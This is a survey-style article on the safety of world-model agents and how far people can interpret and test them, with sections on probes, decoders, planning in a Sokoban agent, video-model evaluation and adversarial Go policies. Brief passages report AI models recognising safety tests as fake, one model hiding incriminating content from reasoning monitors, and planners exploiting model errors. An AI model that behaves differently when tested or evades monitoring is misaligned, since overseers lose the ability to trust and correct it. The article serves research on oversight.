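Engineers can read one part of his own design, the intrinsic cost, because it is a formula. They could log the predicted cost of every plan the agent considered and see which term ruled out a plan, which no one can do with an ordinary language model. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the encoder, the world model, the critic and the fast policy, which are all learned, so a correct formula doesn't determine that behaviour any more than a well-written document determines a chatbot's.

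Language models also pick up human habits, including ordinary courtesy and respect for rules, by imitating human text before anyone trains them with a reward, an advantage that Byrnes stresses. An agent that learns by prediction and acts by planning doesn't pick up these habits automatically. If it watches videos of cooks who stop when a child comes near, it learns that cooks stop, but it will stop too only if stopping serves its own objective. Byrnes therefore warns against taking the courtesy of today's chatbots as evidence about agents of LeCun's or Silver's kind. The advantage also shrinks as developers train language models more heavily with rewards.

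### A predictor that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, would remove the objective. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains the world but doesn't act in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system keeps several theories when the data fit more than one, so that it can report doubt instead of confidently giving a wrong answer. Bengio had long been among the most worried researchers in the field, but by January 2026 this research had changed his outlook on safety "by a big margin", he told Goldman (2026).

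A world model without a planner only predicts what will happen. It has no goal of getting a mug onto a shelf, so it has no incentive to push aside a hand that is in the way.

However, a short program can turn a predictor into an agent. The program, called a planner, gets the predictor's estimate of the chance that each available action will reach a given goal, carries out the action with the highest estimate, and repeats. LeCun's agent is essentially a world model with a planner attached. Anyone with access to a good predictor could write a planner, and companies that want work done would have a strong incentive to. Whether the predictor stays passive therefore depends on who controls it.

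Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the predictor to guard other agents. Before an agent acts, the guard estimates P(harm | a) and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. This separates judging harm from pursuing the task, which LeCun's single cost function doesn't do. But someone still has to define harm, and an agent that proposes enough actions will eventually find one that the guard misjudges. Considering several plausible theories helps the guard avoid such errors. If one theory predicts that a hand is behind the box, the guard can block the push even though the others predict that the way is clear. It can't do so if none of its theories includes the hand.

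## Can people read what such a system knows and plans?

A guardrail can stop a robot arm from hitting a hand only if the model's latent state represents the hand, so engineers need a way to find out what that state contains. With a chatbot, they can start by asking it questions. Its answers may be wrong, but they are in words, as are the intermediate steps that many language models write out first. Engineers can't question a world model trained on video and motor commands in words, because it takes in images and actions and outputs predicted latent states or images.

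A system trained as a JEPA has no built-in link between its internal numbers and human concepts, so people have to make one after training. A language model's last step turns its internal numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary, whereas JEPA training ties a latent state only to other latent states. Under the LeJEPA theorem, even an ideal encoder may rotate the true quantities, so that one internal number mixes several of them.

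### What a vocabulary makes possible

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues showed how much a vocabulary helps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for translating a language model's internal states into words. At layer ℓ of the network, each position t in the text has a list of numbers, h(ℓ, t). A small change in this list spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final lists at that position and later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

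J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

To read a state h, they compute

softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h)),

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to score words, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The words it produced showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading and had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared. When the researchers removed the corresponding states, the model sometimes showed new harmful tendencies.

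The lens covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary item, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Anthropic also says in its summary that the model does not use the readable states for most of what it does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts.

The method also depends on W, the matrix that converts its results into words. Engineers could calculate how a world model's latent state affects its later latent states, but without such a matrix they would only get another list of unnamed numbers.

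Written reasoning has also become a less dependable guide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model in September, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, but the company wants auditing techniques that go beyond reading the reasoning.

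### What a probe can prove

The usual tool for models without words is the linear probe. Let g be the list of numbers inside the network, and suppose the probe has to choose among several classes, such as "hand near" and "no hand near". For each class k it has a list of weights wₖ and computes the score

lₖ = wₖ · g,

then picks the class with the highest score. People have to label examples to train it.

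A probe can succeed without revealing much about the model. If a hand is obvious in the camera image, a probe might detect it from the pixels alone. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input and attribute only the improvement over that baseline to the model.

A probe can find information in a system that the system doesn't use. Suppose the latent state is z = (h, m), where h is the distance to the nearest hand and m the distance to the mug, and the policy sets the arm's speed to 0 · h + 2 · m. A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers h exactly. But at any given distance from the mug, the arm moves just as fast with the hand 2 centimetres away as with the hand 50 centimetres away.

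To test for use, researchers change the state and watch the behaviour. Replacing g with

g′ = g + αwₖ

raises the score for class k by α‖wₖ‖². If the class is "hand near" and the arm slows down, the information affects the action. A large α can produce a state that no camera image would ever cause, however, and the arm's response then shows little about normal operation.

The method that exposed the printed text on the X-rays started from the model's output, so nobody had to suspect the text beforehand, as they would have with a probe.

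### Where a video model represents motion

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* applied probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder and of VideoMAE-v2. In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy at telling physically possible clips from impossible ones jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the layers, peaked in the middle and declined towards the output. An engineer who probes only the output may therefore underestimate what the encoder has computed, and a planner that receives only the output gets a representation in which this distinction is harder to detect.

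The researchers then made videos of a single ball moving in a straight line. Probes could read its speed from the early layers, but its direction only from a third of the way through the network onwards. V-JEPA 2 seems to work differently from a physics engine, which would compute the direction once and reuse it to judge whether a motion is possible. The probes for direction and for impossible events relied on almost entirely separate parts of the model's state, with an overlap of only 7 to 13%, about what chance would produce.

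Next, the researchers suppressed the short-range connections that combine neighbouring image patches and frames at this depth. In the strongest version, the direction probe's R² fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and detection of impossible clips fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Object recognition in still photographs barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. The encoder therefore needs these connections to work out motion.

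Changing the direction stored in the state was much harder than reading it. When the researchers pushed the state along the weights of a single probe, the direction they then read out was still more than 80 degrees from the target. A random direction would be 90 degrees off on average. The error fell below half a degree only after they found dozens more probes, each using information the earlier ones had not, and pushed along all of them at once. In language models, by contrast, a single such push can often control behaviour as complex as refusing a request.

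An engineer trying to correct a robot by editing its latent state could therefore change the one direction that a probe reads and leave the original motion stored in the rest. The study also used probes to check its edits, so it doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2's predictions would have changed to match them. It didn't cover collisions and forces, which matter most to a robot arm.

### Turning the state back into a picture

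A picture is easier to interpret than a probe's score. A JEPA has no decoder, so engineers have to train one afterwards. This decoder d learns to rebuild each image x from its latent state z by minimising

‖d(z) − x‖².

The decoder also learns from images, so it can draw details that the latent state doesn't contain. Suppose the state records where a mug is but not whether it is full, and nine out of ten mugs in the decoder's training images were empty. A decoder trained to minimise squared error would draw the average of the training images that match the state, which looks almost like an empty mug. A generative decoder would draw a sharp image of an empty mug about nine times out of ten. In both cases an engineer would probably conclude that the state records the mug as empty, and might let the arm tip it over.

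When an encoder and an attached component produce a good result together, nobody can tell how much came from the encoder. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, calls this the attribution problem. The problem also arises when developers attach a language model to describe what a video encoder has processed, because the language model can write a plausible description from its own knowledge of typical scenes. Liu argues that this effect exists but does not measure its size.

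Decoders can also leave things out. A hand that covers 2% of the image adds little to the squared error, so the decoder may never learn to draw it properly even if z represents it. An engineer can check for omissions by changing the scene, for example by filling the mug with coffee. If the decoded picture doesn't change, either z doesn't represent the coffee or the decoder doesn't draw it, and a probe trained on z can help to establish which.

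### Symbols and sparse features

Liu tried to avoid the attribution problem by attaching a component that has no knowledge of scenes. It first converts each of V-JEPA 2's latent vectors into a shorter vector v with a small learned projection. It then replaces v with the number of the closest of eight reference vectors e₁ to e₈:

s = the k that minimises ‖v − eₖ‖.

The reference vectors come from the latent vectors, without labels, and V-JEPA 2 stays frozen. Each clip becomes 1,568 symbols that engineers can count and compare.

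The experiment used 48 clips of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. Only five of the eight symbols remained in use, and the same symbol dominated in all five actions. It was the most common symbol in nearly all archery clips, about 90% of bowling clips and 70% of marching clips. Knowing the symbol gave at most 0.117 bits of information about which of two actions a clip showed, whereas perfectly distinguishing two equally common actions would give 1 bit.

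Liu reports highly significant differences between actions, but acknowledges that the tests count patches of the same clip as independent observations. In the strongest contrast, three of the ten marching clips and none of the ten archery clips had an unusual symbol. All three would fall in the same group by chance about 21% of the time. The backgrounds also differed, with archery outdoors and bowling indoors. Liu suggests that the shared symbol reflects physics common to all the actions, but eight symbols may be too few to separate them.

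Sparse autoencoders offer a much larger vocabulary. A network can represent more features than it has numbers, so a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the network's list e as a longer list c, ideally with most entries at zero, and then rebuilds the original:

c = σ(A(e − b) + b′) and ê = Dc + b.

Training adjusts A, D and b′. The offset b is fixed or learned, and the function σ sets many entries to zero. Researchers hope each entry of c will stand for one thing a person can name, such as water.

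In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this on three image models, including DINOv2, which some robot world models use as a frozen encoder. They trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder for each model on each of three photograph collections, giving 27 combinations. The autoencoders reconstructed the models' activations well, with an R² between 0.89 and 0.99.

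To test whether the entries meant anything, the researchers had a captioning model describe 16 patches of each photograph. A language model used the captions for five photographs, and the strength of a given entry's response to each patch, to propose an explanation such as "branches". It then predicted the entry's responses to ten other photographs using only that explanation and their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, with 1 for a perfect match. Average scores for the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

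Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method by having people do the same task for two entries. Across 14 photographs, the people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with so few photographs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may come from the captioning model. More generally, the common measures of interpretability mostly disagreed with one another and with the new score. An autoencoder that rebuilds the state almost perfectly may still have entries that nobody can interpret, and there is no accepted measure for choosing a better autoencoder. The tests used still photographs, so entries for motion or for an approaching hand remain untested.

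### A plan inside a game-playing network

A plan is harder to identify than a fact about the current scene because it concerns actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a plan in an agent that plays Sokoban, as described in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In this puzzle the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

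The agent had learned to play Sokoban from rewards over 250 million moves. Its network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move, but its designers had not given it a world model or a planner. Agents of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero, which plans with a learned model, but they might have been using clever rules of thumb instead of planning.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would specify, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. They trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for a square, so with five possible values to predict it had 160 weights. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than probes trained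 on the board itself.

The researchers combined the predictions for all 64 squares into a map of arrows, most of which formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some maps had gaps, but the researchers could watch others develop. In one puzzle the network first marked a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. It built paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and worked on several at once.

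Probing alone could not show whether the maps influenced the agent's moves or were only a by-product. Bush and colleagues tested this by altering the numbers that represented the plan while the agent was playing, and found that they could make it form and carry out plans the researchers had chosen.

An agent may plan even if it has no separate planner. In LeCun's proposed design, for example, a fast policy sometimes acts without using the world model or the cost module. If such a policy learned to plan internally, a log of the planner's rollouts would not include those plans.

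Sokoban was an unusually easy case. The network stores its numbers in the same 8 by 8 layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each square. The board is fully visible, and a few directions are enough to describe any plan. A robot arm, by contrast, moves continuously among objects it sees only partly, and no one has a comparable list of concepts for describing its plans.

### Plans that people can see

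When an agent has a separate planner, engineers can record every rollout it considers. Each rollout is a video if the agent uses a video model, but a sequence of unlabeled numbers if it uses a latent world model. In their survey of learned simulators, Wang and colleagues note that people can inspect generated video directly, whereas the abstract states of a JEPA make prediction and planning more efficient.

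A latent planner that takes instructions in words can still make plans that people can't read. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, which turns a written instruction into a series of intermediate latent states and searches for actions whose rollouts pass near them. On long, curved routes constrained by hazards, it succeeded more than twice as often as a policy that imitated the same demonstrations. But because the intermediate states are latent, a person can't see whether they lead around a hazard. LAGO deliberately avoids decoding the rollouts into pictures because of the computation required. An engineer could look up the recorded image closest to each intermediate state, but this would show only situations that had already occurred, and the image might differ from the planned state in an important detail.

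Video models make predictions that people can watch, but they produce far too many to review. A planner that compares 500 rollouts of ten steps generates 5,000 images for a single decision. A supervisor could watch just the selected rollout, but the planner selects rollouts that end well. If the task is to put a mug on a shelf, nearly every selected rollout will show the mug arriving safely, including those in which the planner has exploited an error in the model.

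A realistic picture doesn't help the supervisor tell these cases apart. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* cites earlier work in which visual realism was only weakly correlated with physical correctness. Wang and colleagues explain that video models learn which images usually follow others in the training data, which is different from learning physical laws.

Suppose 90% of the grasps in the training videos succeed, and the arm receives a command that would take the gripper 2 centimetres past the mug. A model that follows the command will show a miss. A model that ignores such small differences will show a successful grasp about nine times out of ten. Both films can look equally real, so

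P(realistic film | model follows the command) ≈ P(realistic film | model ignores it),

and seeing a realistic film gives no reason to favour one explanation over the other. A more informative check keeps the first image fixed and varies the command. If shifting the gripper by 2 centimetres never changes the outcome in the film, the model is ignoring the command.

Even an accurate film leaves out information, such as whether the gripper is squeezing the mug hard enough to crack it and what is behind the cardboard box. Some robot models generate the film and the motor commands side by side, so the film may have no influence on the commands, much as a language model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer. Engineers could test this in the same way as with the Sokoban agent, by changing the predicted film inside the model and checking whether the commands change with it.

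## How well do tests predict what such a system does once in use?

People can read little of what a world model has learned or planned, so developers judge it mainly by tests. The easiest test to run compares its predictions with recordings not used in training. But a good score on recordings is weak evidence of what will happen once the system's own actions determine what it sees next.

### Scores on recorded data

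Consider a policy that picks the same action as a recorded expert 99% of the time, in attempts that last 100 steps. On recordings it makes one mistake per attempt on average, and after each mistake the test continues from the expert's next position. A real table offers no such reset. In the worst case, the arm is then in a position that no recording shows, and every later action is wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is

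Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) for t = 1 to 100, or about 37.

A policy that is wrong in 1% of steps on recordings could be wrong in 37% of steps in use. Rollouts have a similar weakness because each prediction starts from the one before.

*World-in-World* (2025) compared video-generating world models in four closed-loop environments, where an agent planned with each model and acted on its predictions. Models with better-looking video did not reliably complete more tasks. Task success depended more on how precisely the video responded to the agent's actions. Extra training on recordings that included actions helped more than starting from a better video generator.

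A small average error can hide a complete failure to predict certain events. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) describes a test in which two world models received the opening images and recorded movements from 105 real robot attempts, and people judged whether the generated videos showed success. For one model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, the estimated success rates of the seven policies were off by only 7.6 percentage points on average, yet it reproduced none of the real successes. The published percentages are consistent with nine successes in 105 attempts, so a model that nearly always shows failure will be nearly right. Accidents are usually even rarer, so a model that never showed one could have a very small average error.

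A system can also succeed in a closed-loop test without the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), a planner closed a door just as well with an untrained predictor, because moving greedily towards the goal image was enough. With simulated snow in the picture, the planner succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with the trained predictor and in none with the untrained one. Without the untrained predictor for comparison, success in the test without snow would have looked like evidence that the world model worked.

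*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, defines the benefit of a world model as the difference in closed-loop success between an agent that predicts before acting and a matched agent that acts directly. It finds no group of benchmarks that measures this benefit separately for each capability, such as coping with hidden objects.

### Where a failure starts

A collision alone doesn't show which component failed. Wang and colleagues therefore divide a system with a world model into six stages, from the data it receives to the updates it learns from. For the robot arm, a fault at any stage could end with the arm hitting a hand:

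| Stage | A fault that leads to a collision |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | No recording shows a hand near the box. |
| State and memory | The camera sees the hand, but the latent state omits it. |
| Dynamics and imagination | The latent state includes the hand, but the rollout shows the arm missing it. |
| Evaluation and planning | The rollout shows the contact, but the cost has no term for it. |
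| Action and control | The plan stops in time, but the command reaches the motors late. |
| Feedback and update | A safety stop halts the arm, but the log records the original command, so the next model learns that this command is harmless. |

Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which a safety-relevant error occurred. For example, if the latent state omitted a hand, improving the cost function won't help. Applying this rule requires a log of the observations, latent states, rejected plans and executed commands, which studies of real robots often don't keep.

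They also sort evidence into four levels. Model-level evidence shows whether states and predictions are correct, and planning-level evidence shows whether errors change the chosen plan. Behaviour-level evidence covers what happens when the robot acts, including collisions and near misses. Operational evidence shows whether a system stays safe over time, as its software changes and it has to rely on its alarms and backup controls. Success at one level doesn't establish success at the next.

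For planning, they recommend scoring the same set of plans in the world model and in an independent simulator. If τ̂ is the plan the world model prefers and τ* the best plan according to the simulator, the loss from trusting the world model is

U(τ*) − U(τ̂),

where U is a plan's value in the simulator. This would also count dangerous plans that the world model rated as safe. It can't reveal a problem with the list itself, since perfect scoring is no use if every plan on the list is unsafe. Wang and colleagues found no established version of this comparison in the studies they examined.

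The survey cites 163 works but doesn't count them by level. It describes research at the operational level as especially thin, because most studies test a single detector, backup controller or release, and few follow a system through repeated updates. One experiment it cites used a world model's prediction errors to detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. The experiment showed that detection was possible, but not that an alarm would come in time to prevent a crash. For example, a robot arm moving at half a metre per second reaches a hand 10 centimetres away in 0.2 seconds. An alarm that correctly detects the danger after 0.15 seconds is too late to prevent contact if the brakes need another 0.1 seconds to stop the arm.

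There are also gaps between the levels. Few of the studies measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans it then selects. None of the evaluation resources Wang and colleagues examined combines tests of the accuracy of the internal state, the ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, timely intervention and the ability to return to an earlier version. They don't claim to have found every relevant study, so some of these gaps may be smaller than they appear.

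### Counting faults in existing systems

Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, tested six existing video models, mostly on driving scenes and in one case on robot scenes. Errors included cars appearing from nowhere and traffic lights floating in the air. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is realistic, the models averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. They did worst at keeping objects consistent from frame to frame, scoring 1.8 to 2.2.

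Two AI models gave these scores. Baraldi and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is more reliable, and the videos differed in length, so small differences in score mean little.

The review also covers robot controllers. It counts some as world models even though they turn images and written instructions directly into movements, which makes them policies. Two of them, Octo and RT-1-X, attempted tasks in a simulator, such as placing one object on another. RoboGen, which uses a language model to set up tasks and rewards and then trains skills in simulation, had its own simulator. The table gives success rates on the developers' example tasks, followed by those on new instructions:

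| Controller | Moved the right object | Grasped it | Put it on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 47.9%, then 16% | 46.5%, then 9.3% | 16.0%, then 0% |
| RT-1-X | 16.5%, then 29.3% | 9.1%, then 14.7% | 1.7%, then 4% |
| RoboGen | 100%, then 100% | 50%, then 14% | 50%, then 71% |

Octo did better than RT-1-X on the example tasks but worse on the new instructions, so a developer who chose between them by the example tasks would have picked the worse model for the new instructions.

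RoboGen broke physical constraints, for instance by hitting the table with its gripper, in five of its 11 tasks (45.5%), often several times per task. The figure for Octo and RT-1-X was 5%, with isolated incidents. But RoboGen's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 77%, and the comparison mixes different robots and simulators. Baraldi and colleagues identify a plausible cause for some of RoboGen's problems. Its high-level plans take account of delicate objects, but the reward for each step measures only the distance from the desired position.

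### What a clean record proves

Small samples are a bigger problem when the failures are rare. If a system's true failure rate is p and its trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly

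p = 3 / n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The robot arms in the V-JEPA 2 experiments reached a target position in all 20 attempts, so their true failure rate could still be about 14%.

Showing that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, including resetting the equipment, the trials take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break. If one trial fails, the required number rises to about 47,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a robot arm that makes 1,000 grasps a day will fail about every ten days.

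A clean test record is less convincing when developers have tested many versions of a policy. Suppose they produce 20 versions, each with a 3% failure rate, and test each one 100 times. The chance that at least one version has no failures is about 62%. If they release that version and report only its result, the policy will appear to have improved when it has not. Testing the chosen version again in fresh trials would correct this.

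### Trials that repeat one another

The formula assumes that each trial provides new information. Robot trials often don't, because laboratories reuse the same table, lighting and objects. If engineers repeat each of 30 arrangements ten times, the 300 trials may amount to far fewer. A common approximation for the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of repetitions and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If repeating an arrangement always gives the same outcome, they are worth 30, and the limit is nearly 10%.

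Even independent trials may be run in conditions that don't match those in use. Suppose a person's hand is within reach in 1% of a robot arm's movements in a real kitchen, and the arm hits it half the time. The collision rate in use would be 1 in 200 movements. In a laboratory that keeps people away from the table, the rate would be zero no matter how many trials were run.

Testing the dangerous situation directly takes far fewer trials. If the arm avoids a hand-shaped dummy in 300 varied trials, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 1%. Hands are within reach in 1% of movements, so the arm would probably hit a hand in fewer than 1 in 10,000 movements. Random testing would need 30,000 trials to show this. But direct testing requires a good estimate of how often hands are within reach, and it covers only the hazards that someone thought to test. Wang and colleagues recommend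 reporting results separately for ordinary conditions, natural changes, rare hazards and deliberate interference, because a single average would hide the differences.

Updating the system also makes earlier test results less reliable, because retraining the encoder can change what the latent state means and make an old alarm threshold wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of tests on both the old and new versions, then running the new version on live data without letting it control anything. They also suggest testing whether engineers can quickly restore the old version.

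### Testing a policy inside a video

With a world model, developers can test a policy in generated video as often as they like, without the cost of real trials. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, using an adapted version of the video generator Veo 2. The video model, which supplies the physics, takes images from four cameras and a sequence of planned arm positions, and generates what the cameras would see next. The policy, which also follows written instructions, responds to the generated images, and the loop continues for eight seconds.

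The team ran eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in a video model and on a real two-armed robot. People judged success in both settings, and the video model ranked the eight versions accurately. Across all its experiments, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

The team then used an image editor to add things that the policies had not met in training, such as a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to pick up. It built the same scenes in the laboratory to check the predictions. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least, a new background more and an unfamiliar object most. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.86. The team also measured errors in ranking with

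(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the video model orders i and j wrongly],

where each R is a real success rate and the bracket counts as 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. The result was 0.06. With four conditions, for example, one swapped pair whose real rates differ by 12 points would give this value. There were only a few conditions, however, so neither number is precise.

Generated scenes are especially useful for testing situations too dangerous to stage, such as a request for "the bottle" when one of several bottles is hazardous. The team found potentially unsafe behaviour in such videos and reproduced examples on the real robot, which shows that the method can find real dangers. To estimate how many it misses, researchers would also have to run real trials of scenes where the robot appeared to behave safely in the video.

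Three 2026 papers report close agreement between their systems' results and those of real robots. *RoboWorld* compares its results for eight policies with their rankings on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot results. *ProWorld* compares results for 12 combinations of policy and task, and also tests two other world models, Cosmos 3 Nano and Ctrl-World. *PlayWorld* uses a world model that learned from a robot's own undirected play, so it is the closest of the three to learning without labels.

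| Test environment | Correlation with real success rates |
|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | 0.989 |
| *ProWorld* | 0.95 |
| *PlayWorld* | 0.88 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because the policies and tasks differ. The real-world results are also uncertain. *PlayWorld* used 20 real trials per policy, and a policy that succeeds in ten of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

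### Good rankings and wrong rates

Predicted success rates can correlate closely with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of real attempts and a video model predicts 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is 1. A developer could use these predictions to pick the best policy, but couldn't tell from them whether that policy is good enough to use.

Veo's predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, which is the safer error. Other models overestimate success. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they are in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline world models showed failed grasps as completed tasks, and their predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average. Training the models to make the video follow the robot's actions cut this error to 7.1 points. Both figures were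 measured against a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

Predicted success rates can be too high partly because the training data contain too few failures. According to the lines *ProWorld*'s developers fitted, a policy with a real success rate of 10% would have received a prediction of about 26% before they added failed attempts to the data, and about 19% afterwards. The correlation between predicted and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so it barely reflected the improvement that matters most for weak policies.

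Even the ranking of policies can depend on a technical setting. Video models refine each image in several steps, and using fewer steps saves time. With two steps, some of the models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on real robots. Models trained to make their latent states predictable over time ranked the two correctly. A developer who speeds up a test this way would need to check it against real trials again.

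*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether policies fail in world models for the right reasons. It tests seven models against two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot, and records whether each failed attempt came from choosing the wrong thing to do or from carrying out the right plan badly. Suppose an arm drops the mug in 30% of real attempts and reaches for the wrong object in 10%, while the world model shows these rates reversed. Both give a success rate of 60%, but an engineer relying on the world model would work on the wrong problem.

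The error in these frequencies averaged between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points on tasks with two simulated arms. The models, including the one that best predicted overall success, also did poorly at showing which stage of a task different policies tend to fail at.

Zhang and colleagues looked for places where a slight change in a scene, such as moving a basket, made a policy's success rate drop sharply. In 95.2% of these cases on the two-armed tasks, the world models understated the drop. This is the most worrying result for safety, because engineers who used such a test to decide how far a basket can move before the robot becomes unreliable would set the limit too wide.

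### One wrong observation

A test should also cover what happens when a sensor gives false information. A system without memory recovers as soon as the next correct image arrives, but a world model may carry the error forward in its latent state. A simple memory shows why. Let the state h change at each step according to

h′ = a·h + b·o,

where o is the new observation and a and b are fixed numbers. An error δ in one observation changes the state by bδ, and k steps later the remaining error is aᵏbδ. With a = 0.5, about 3% of it remains after five steps. With a = 0.99, about 95% remains. A model needs a value near 1 to remember a mug hidden behind a box, and the same value makes it remember a mug that was never there.

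*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) measured how memory changes the effect of a disturbed observation in a small network. Parmar disturbed one observation and divided the resulting error in the network's state by the error in a network without memory. The ratio was 2.26 at the first step, and training on disturbed inputs lowered it to 0.92. In a second design, which includes randomness in its state as Dreamer's does, the ratio was 0.65, so the memory reduced the error.

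These numbers don't support a strong warning. Parmar defines a persistent error as one whose ratio stays far above 1 after the first step, but the ratio he measured was 1.01 at the second step and 0.021 at the fifth. Reward fell by about 0.2%. The network was tiny and had not been trained before the measurement, so it had never learned to remember anything useful. He also tested DreamerV3, but only a debugging version with artificial observations, and found a first-step ratio of about 0.03. His finding that the effect depends on the design is plausible, but the size of the effect in a trained robot model remains unknown.

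Random faults and deliberate interference also need different tests. Testing a system with a dirty lens or a dropped frame doesn't show how it handles inputs chosen to cause errors. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence that survives one fixed disturbance may fail against an opponent who can adapt to the defence.

### The Go programs that lost to strange play

The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

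The program that beat KataGo was weak enough for human amateurs to beat. It won by creating unusual positions in which KataGo made serious mistakes. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs that the winning program had not trained against, and a skilled human could learn it and win without a computer's help.

Ordinary testing would not have found this weakness. KataGo had played millions of games, far more trials than any robot will complete, but against opponents who played sensible Go. The flaw was in its learned evaluation of positions, which corresponds to the critic in LeCun's design. Its world model was not the source, because KataGo searches with the exact rules of the game.

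Repairs have helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Gleave and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the problem, training repeatedly against new opponents, and switching to a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood opponents newly trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks exploited the same general weakness in a different form. A repaired system may therefore pass the test it used to fail and still have the flaw.

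Go is a favourable case for testing, because the rules are exact, the score is clear and games take almost no resources to play. Robots have none of these advantages, but the objects they handle don't search for their weak points as a Go opponent can. The closest equivalent is model exploitation, in which the robot's own planner chooses actions that look good only because its learned model is wrong.

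### What language models share

Several of these obstacles also affect language models. A chatbot that gives no harmful answer in 300 independent conversations could still give one in about 1% of conversations. Test questions differ from what users ask, retraining changes the system, and users look for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Developers also often use one AI model to judge another, so the judge's errors affect the result, as they may have in Baraldi and colleagues' scores.

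Other obstacles are specific to systems that act physically through learned predictions:

- A developer can test thousands of copies of a chatbot at once on the software that users will receive. Each robot trial takes up a machine, and a failed one may break something.
- A video model used for testing can share the policy's blind spots.
- A correct movement can cause harm if it comes a tenth of a second late, whereas a late answer from a chatbot is still the same answer.

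Some language models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A robot policy may also behave differently when tested on generated video, even if it can't recognise a test, because generated video differs slightly from camera images.

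## What do developers publish and regulators require?

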